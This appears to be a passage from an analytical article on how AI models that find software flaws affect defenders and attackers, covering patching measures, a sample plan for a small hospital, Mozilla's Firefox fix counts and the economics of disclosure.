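Cerkovnik also acknowledged that product security teams had told the same session they were "inundated" with reports, so for them the alarm was not exaggerated. A dramatic name may help a security manager get money from a board that has ignored duller warnings, but forum participants reported extra work from answering frightened executives. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. "Patch wave" is probably the most useful name because it describes the work operators can expect, although it also implies that the work will soon pass.

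### Measures that work against unknown flaws

The Five Eyes statement contains no figures on how well its measures work. The evidence for most of them is indirect and comes from how break-ins happen.

An inventory lists the programs an organisation runs, their versions, the machines they are on and the person responsible for each. A good one also covers components inside other products, such as a copy of Java inside an accounting program. An inventory doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but it would have saved many operators the hours they spent in October working out whether they used PHP. Keeping one is hard. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the CVE forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it difficult to match a flawed component to the products that contain it.

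The clearest figures come from a British government service that scans the public sector's internet-facing systems, tells organisations how to fix any weaknesses it finds, and follows up until they do. According to longform.social, which cites the government's website, the time taken to fix flaws in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, fell from 50 days to eight. For other flaws, it fell from 53 days to 32. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group and don't measure break-ins, and the reminders may have helped as much as the information.

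Automatic updates install without waiting for staff to act. Some, called hotpatches, can also avoid the wait for a restart by changing a program while it is running. NHS England (2026) reports that Microsoft began turning on hotpatch security updates by default for eligible Windows devices in May, through the Windows Autopatch service. A faulty update can also spread automatically, so operators should still install updates in stages.

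Taking a system off the internet protects it from outside attackers, whatever flaws it has. Suppose a company has 20 internet-facing systems, each with a 5% chance of a break-in during a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is 64%. If the company needs only eight of those systems and takes the other 12 offline, the chance falls to 34%. In practice, the risk varies between systems and is often highest for forgotten ones, because nobody has been patching them.

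Network separation limits how far an intruder can go. If the reception computers can't connect to the backup server, someone who breaks into one of them needs another flaw or password to reach the backups. AISI's simulated attacks support this measure only indirectly. The models started inside small networks that nobody was defending, so their success shows how exposed such networks are, but not how much separation would have slowed the models.

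Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protects against the use of stolen passwords. These ranked ahead of software flaws in Verizon's breach reports until 2026. Multi-factor authentication does not stop attacks on flaws like PHP2Shell, which attackers could use without logging in.

A firewall rule can block requests that look like a known attack until a patch is ready. Security companies used such rules for PHP. Attackers may get past a rule by changing the request, and a rule that is too broad will block real customers. Operators should use the rule to gain days and set a date for the patch.

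Only replacing an unsupported system fully removes the danger it poses. An operator that can't afford a replacement can move the system to a separate part of the network and allow only the connections it needs.

Finally, an operator can rehearse emergency patching. Staff choose a routine update and install it as if attacks had already begun, timing each step. They may discover that only one person knows a password, that nobody can approve a shutdown at night or that a backup doesn't restore. There is little direct evidence that rehearsals reduce break-ins, but it is much better to find these problems before an attack than during one.

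### A small hospital with ten hours a week

The staff of a hypothetical hospital can spend ten hours a week on security. The hospital has 150 office computers, a gateway through which doctors log in from home, a public website, a few servers and an old scanner whose operating system no longer gets updates. It buys all its software.

The hospital should not start with the CVE list, because more than 300 new entries appeared every day in 2026. Reading them at one minute each would take 35 hours a week. A restricted AI model would not help much either, because the hospital can't repair its suppliers' code and would need their permission to test the systems they own. The hospital already benefits from the head start whenever a supplier uses one of these models and releases a fix.

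The remote-access gateway comes first because anyone on the internet can reach it, and an intruder who takes it over may be able to enter the rest of the network. NHS England warns that such devices are highly attractive to attackers and advises patching them as soon as possible when a critical flaw appears. The table shows a possible plan for the first six weeks, with invented but plausible times.

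| Week | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update the gateway | 2 |
| 1 | List everything the internet can reach and switch off what nobody needs | 8 |
| 2 | Require a second proof of identity for remote access and administrators | 10 |
| 3 | Turn on automatic updates, starting with ten office computers | 6 |
| 3 | List the remaining software and sign up for suppliers' alerts | 4 |
| 4–5 | Separate the scanner and the backups from the office network | 20 |
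| 6 | Restore a backup and rehearse an emergency patch | 10 |

The office computers can wait until week 3 because strangers can't connect to them directly. Updating all 150 by hand once a month takes ten hours if staff spend four minutes on each. With automatic updates, checking the pilot group and dealing with failures might take two hours, which would free eight of the roughly 43 hours available each month for other work.

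The scanner is harder to deal with, because replacing it could cost more than the whole security budget and doctors may need it more than any other machine. Staff can allow it to connect only to the system that stores its images. They should ask the manufacturer first, because blocking other connections could interrupt patients' treatment. The hospital should also budget for a replacement, since an intruder who reaches the image storage system could still attack the scanner.

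After six weeks, the hospital should use its remaining hours for work it can postpone, such as improving the inventory, so that an emergency can take the whole week. Suppose the gateway's maker announces a critical flaw on a Tuesday evening and promises a fix for the next morning. The staff know from their list that they are affected, and the doctors have already agreed that remote access may be closed overnight, so the staff close it. On Wednesday they save the gateway's logs, install the fix, check for intruders and reopen access. Doctors can't log in from home for one night, but the wards keep working.

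## Whether defenders come out ahead in the end

Even a well-prepared hospital has to deal with new flaws as long as they keep coming. Many people in security expect the flow to slow eventually, because AI could help defenders remove flaws faster than developers add them. Mozilla's engineers made the most confident version of this argument in April, when they released Firefox 150. They wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all.

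Mozilla argues that attackers have long had an advantage because a browser contains more code than its defenders can check by hand, and an attacker needs only one mistake. Fuzzing missed many flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code, so an attacker who could pay for months of reading had a good chance of finding one. AI now does this reading cheaply, and Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't. By Mozilla's reasoning, defenders who run such a model first can fix the flaws before attackers find them.

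Anthropic also expects important code to become much harder to attack, after a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly. For that to happen, existing code has to have few serious flaws left, the fixes have to be sound, new code has to add fewer flaws than defenders remove, and the fixes have to reach the machines that need them.

### Whether old code runs out of flaws

Researchers were already debating in 2004 whether finding flaws helps defenders. That year, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* tested whether people find fewer flaws in a program as it ages. He found no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0, so he could not rule out that people would keep finding flaws at the same rate for years. If so, these programs contain so many flaws that fixing some of them does little to make the programs safer.

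Two years later, Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful result for OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine*. They traced 140 flaws to the versions that introduced them and found that 87 were already present when their seven-and-a-half-year study period began in 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws, which would leave roughly 42. The decline was slow, though, and slower than Ozment had first calculated from less data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005).

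Reports can also fall because fewer people are looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no measure of the searchers' effort or skill. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people writing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Ozment and Schechter's 2006 estimate could cover only flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was in the code for most of the period they studied.

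A program's stock of flaws can mean all the flaws in the code or only those that current tools can find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. One model can find 300 of them, and a later model can find 700, including the same 300.

| Stage | Flaws in the program | Flaws the newest model can find |
|---|---|---|
| Before any scan | 1,000 | 300 |
| After defenders fix those 300 | 700 | 0 |
| When the later model arrives | 700 | 400 |
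| After defenders fix those 400 | 300 | 0 |

If fixes and other changes add no new flaws, the total can only fall. But the program looks clean after the first round, and then a better model reveals 400 flaws to both attackers and defenders. The total is finite, but nobody can work out from that how many such rounds there will be. In each round, whoever gets the newer model first also has an advantage.

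Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 found with Mythos Preview. The better model was part of the reason for the increase, but Mozilla's engineers had also greatly improved their methods for running models and filtering the results, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

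In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. AI found roughly 345 of them, by Mozilla's breakdown. People outside Mozilla reported another 41, more than Mozilla used to fix in a month. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, and about two weeks after the release Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found them all.

Defenders still hadn't come out ahead in the autumn. Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws in mid-October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Two weeks later, Firefox 159 fixed 167, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Firefox 160 and 161 fixed 99 and 110, according to 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026) and OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026). The four releases came out two weeks apart and fixed 453 flaws in total, or about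 245 a month.

These counts are hard to compare directly with earlier ones. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group memory flaws found by its own staff under a single CVE and now publishes each one separately. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 bugs. April's total of 423 is a better comparison because it counts individual bugs. The autumn total is somewhat too low because it leaves out security fixes that Mozilla released in smaller updates between the main versions.

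On this rough comparison, Mozilla was fixing fewer flaws a month in autumn than in April, but about ten times as many as in 2025. The share rated high severity had barely changed, from 66% of the flaws Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150 to 65% of all the flaws fixed in Firefox 159. If defenders were finding and fixing the serious flaws first, that share should have fallen. But Mozilla rates many memory flaws by the type of crash, without checking whether anyone could exploit them, so the danger may have fallen even though the ratings barely changed.

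Earlier data on Firefox had also looked encouraging. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020 and concluded that the browser was becoming less vulnerable. They may well have been right about the flaws that people could find then, but six years later AI models found hundreds more within weeks.

Mozilla argues that better models won't keep finding more flaws forever. Its engineers had not seen a flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Firefox's developers design it in separate parts so that people can understand it. If human understanding limits how obscure a flaw can be, models that match the best researchers will eventually find nearly everything. This is plausible for well-organised code, but the evidence comes from one early model and would not include flaws that no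 current model can find.

Developers of the Linux kernel's BPF subsystem, which lets small programs run safely inside the kernel, were fixing bugs faster than new reports arrived, according to a maintainer whom Linus Torvalds cited on 8 November. Torvalds wrote that most other areas probably hadn't reached that point yet, but that "we *may* be starting to see the tide starting to turn", as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports.

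A shrinking backlog of reports helps the kernel's overloaded maintainers, but it doesn't show how many flaws remain in the code. The next model could lead to many more reports, and many of these bugs don't affect security. The first test version of Linux 7.4 was the largest in the project's history, but much of its size came from Coccinelle, an older tool that makes the same routine change in many places at once. Its size therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a surge in AI-written fixes.

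### Whether AI can write sound fixes

A correct fix removes the mistake for every input that can reach it, keeps the program working as intended and adds no new flaw. A bad fix may only stop the reported crash. For example, suppose a program stores names in a space meant for 64 characters, and someone reports that a 100-character name on the sign-up page crashes it. A developer could stop that crash by limiting names on that page to 64 characters. But if the profile page uses the same storage code, an attacker can still send a long name there. The correct fix checks the length in the storage code, which protects both pages.

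Rerunning the finder's test can't distinguish these two fixes, so developers also have to look for other routes to the same code, try different inputs and run the program's existing tests to check that legitimate names still work. PHP's developers faced this problem on a large scale with PHP2Shell.

The AI Cyber Challenge had already shown that automated repair was possible. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest until August 2025. Competing AI systems found and patched flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs. The organisers knew where those flaws were, but a maintainer in 2026 has to judge patches for flaws that nobody fully understood beforehand.

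The 2026 figures mostly count fixes without measuring their quality. Companies used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but Anthropic did not report how many of the tool's proposed fixes they rejected or how many later failed. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* describes BPF as having more AI-written fixes than bug reports, which is more than Torvalds said, because he didn't identify which patches AI had written.

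The limited evidence on the quality of AI-written fixes is mixed. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that most of the fixes he discussed needed no changes, while curl's maintainers more often had to write their own. The bank can judge a fix by how its own systems behave, but curl's code has to work in billions of installations that its maintainers have never seen.

Firefox's record is better evidence of AI's ability to find flaws than of its ability to repair them. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla's engineers describe long days over several months and say that every bug needs care to fix properly.

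Faulty fixes would mostly slow defenders down rather than stop them. If one fix in 20 adds a new flaw of the same kind, removing 1,000 flaws takes about 1,053 fixes, and if one in five does, it takes 1,250. An incomplete fix can do more harm, because the maintainer closes the report and operators believe they are safe, while the published change shows attackers where to look. People write faulty and incomplete fixes too, so the useful comparison is between AI-written and human-written fixes for the same flaws, judged by reviewers who don't know who wrote each one.

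### Whether new code will have fewer flaws

Older research gives little reason to expect new code to be safer. Ozment and Schechter found that the code added in each OpenBSD version had between 0 and 33 reported flaws per million lines. The highest figure was for a version that introduced new encryption software, which people probably searched more closely for flaws. Using data up to 2020, Shi and colleagues concluded that newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. OpenBSD had improved largely because at least 61% of its code had stayed the same for seven and a half years while people removed the flaws in it.

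AI could weaken that process by making it easy to write and rewrite code. Chris Wysopal (2026) takes this pessimistic view in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*. Mozilla's engineers see a related risk. If AI helps programs grow beyond what people can understand, flaws may become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

The number of new flaws that reach users depends on how much code developers release, how many flaws it contains and how many of those they catch before release. Suppose a company used to release 100,000 lines a year with ten serious flaws. With AI it writes 300,000 lines at the same flaw rate, so there are 30 flaws. Scanning before release has to catch 20 of them to keep the number reaching users at ten. If it catches 27, three reach users, and the company is better off than before even though it writes three times as much code.

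Fixing a flaw before release takes far less work than fixing it later, because no operator has to install a patch, nobody needs an embargo, and the developer still remembers the code. In the spring, Mozilla planned to have AI check each change to Firefox as developers submitted it, and its engineers expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files.

AI scanning won't catch every flaw. A scan of FFmpeg in 2003 could have found the harmless error that later became a vulnerability, but to find the vulnerability in 2010, a scan would have had to connect that error with the reorganised code around it. A model may also miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, so a company that uses one model to write code should use another to check it.

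AI could also help developers remove whole types of flaw. Mozilla writes some of Firefox in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, but it can't stop other work to rewrite decades of older code. Cheaper programming might make that rewrite possible, although Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's rules about whom to trust. Mozilla got a similar benefit from an earlier design change. After several researchers escaped Firefox's protective sandbox by altering certain shared objects, Mozilla's engineers locked those objects by default. In 2026 they saw AI models try the same method many times and fail.

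These gains depend on somebody running the scans. A browser maker will run them, but a person who asks AI for a small program to run a club's website may never check it or install a fix. So the safest software may become much safer while the total number of flawed programs grows.

### Machines that never get the fix

Soon after the Firefox 150 release, Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that AI favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition unusually well because it updates itself, and in November Mozilla was still sending fixes to version 115, released in 2023.

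Many machines are hard to patch. A cheap router or camera may have no automatic updates, an owner who has forgotten it, and a manufacturer that has stopped supporting it or closed down. When researchers find a flaw in a library inside such a device, fixing the library doesn't help the owner. Publishing the fix can make things worse, because attackers learn of a flaw that will stay open for as long as the device is in use.

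Rescorla's paper contains a simple way to work out when finding and publishing a flaw does more good than harm. If nobody publishes the flaw, there is some chance that an attacker finds it. Users then suffer secret attacks, followed by public ones once somebody notices. If a defender publishes it with a fix, users avoid the secret attacks but still face public ones until they patch. Publishing reduces the expected harm if:

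chance that an attacker finds it × (harm from secret attacks + harm after publication) > harm after publication

The table applies this to three kinds of machine, with invented amounts of harm.

| Machine | Harm from secret attacks | Harm after publication | Publishing helps if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Server that staff patch after some weeks | 10 | 10 | 50% |
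| Device that never gets updates | 10 | 100 | 91% |

AI makes attackers more likely to find the flaw themselves, which favours publishing it. It also helps them turn a published fix into an exploit faster, which increases the harm to anyone who patches late. For a browser, the first effect easily outweighs the second. A library such as wolfSSL runs in all three kinds of machine, so publishing a flaw in it can protect most users and expose the rest.

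Replacing an abandoned device is the only lasting fix. If owners replaced a tenth of the remaining devices each year, about half would still be in use after six and a half years. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require at least five years of security updates for products that go on sale from December 2027. It does little for devices people already own, and some devices will stay in use after their support ends. Owners can limit the danger by taking these devices off the internet, but only if they know they have them.

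### Why attackers might gain more

Mistakes do less harm to attackers than to defenders. An attacker whose AI-built exploits fail nine times out of ten loses a few dollars on each failure and still has one that works. But if one in ten AI-written patches breaks something, an operator may have to shut down a hospital system. The same model can therefore be more useful for attack than for defence, even if its error rate is the same for both. Attackers also don't have to wait for approval or a maintenance window.

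Rescorla cites an older argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson that a large number of rarely triggered flaws favours attackers, because finding one is easier than finding them all. Suppose a program had 1,000 flaws and defenders have fixed 900 of them. An attacker who finds ten of the original flaws at random has about a 65% chance that at least one is still unfixed.

That calculation assumes the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, an attacker will mostly find flaws that defenders have already fixed. If each of the attacker's ten flaws has a 99% chance of being fixed, the chance that at least one is open falls to about 10%. Mozilla's optimism depends on this overlap. The overlap is strongest when defenders scan with the best available model, rescan when a better one appears and deliver fixes quickly. A project that scans only once gets much less protection.

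A single unpatched flaw is often not enough for an attack. Mozilla's engineers point out that an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer through Firefox, because the browser isolates each website. Defenders can then stop the attack by fixing any one of those flaws. A cheap camera may have no such isolation, so a single flaw can give an attacker control of the whole device.

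### How to tell who is gaining

The number of disclosed flaws can't show whether defenders come out ahead, because it also depends on how hard people search and what they catalogue. The following measurements would be more useful.

| Measurement | If defenders are pulling ahead | If attackers are gaining more |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding another serious flaw in old code | Rises, even with better models | Falls with each new model |
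| Serious flaws that attackers use before a fix exists | Become rarer | Become more common |
| Fixes that need a second fix | Become rarer | Become more common as AI writes more of them |
| New code | Fewer serious flaws reach users each year | More reach users, despite scanning |
| Machines with known flaws that nobody will patch | Decline as owners replace them | Stay in use, with more published flaws in each |

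The cost of finding a flaw is probably the most informative of these. Before his work on OpenBSD, Schechter had proposed a market for flaws, arguing that the price would show how much labour it takes to find one. Companies do buy flaws, but Ozment and Schechter noted in 2006 that the buyers kept their prices secret. The amount spent on an AI search now offers another measure. Seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, Calif spent less than $200 on Java4Shell, so at least some critical software was still cheap to attack.

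Any such measurement has to separate changes in the code from changes in the model. Researchers could take an open-weight model, which stays the same after release, and run it on the same program every few months with the same instructions and budget. They could run the newest model alongside it. If the old model finds fewer flaws over time while the newest keeps finding serious ones, defenders are fixing only the flaws that older models can find. If both find little, the program is probably running out of exploitable flaws.
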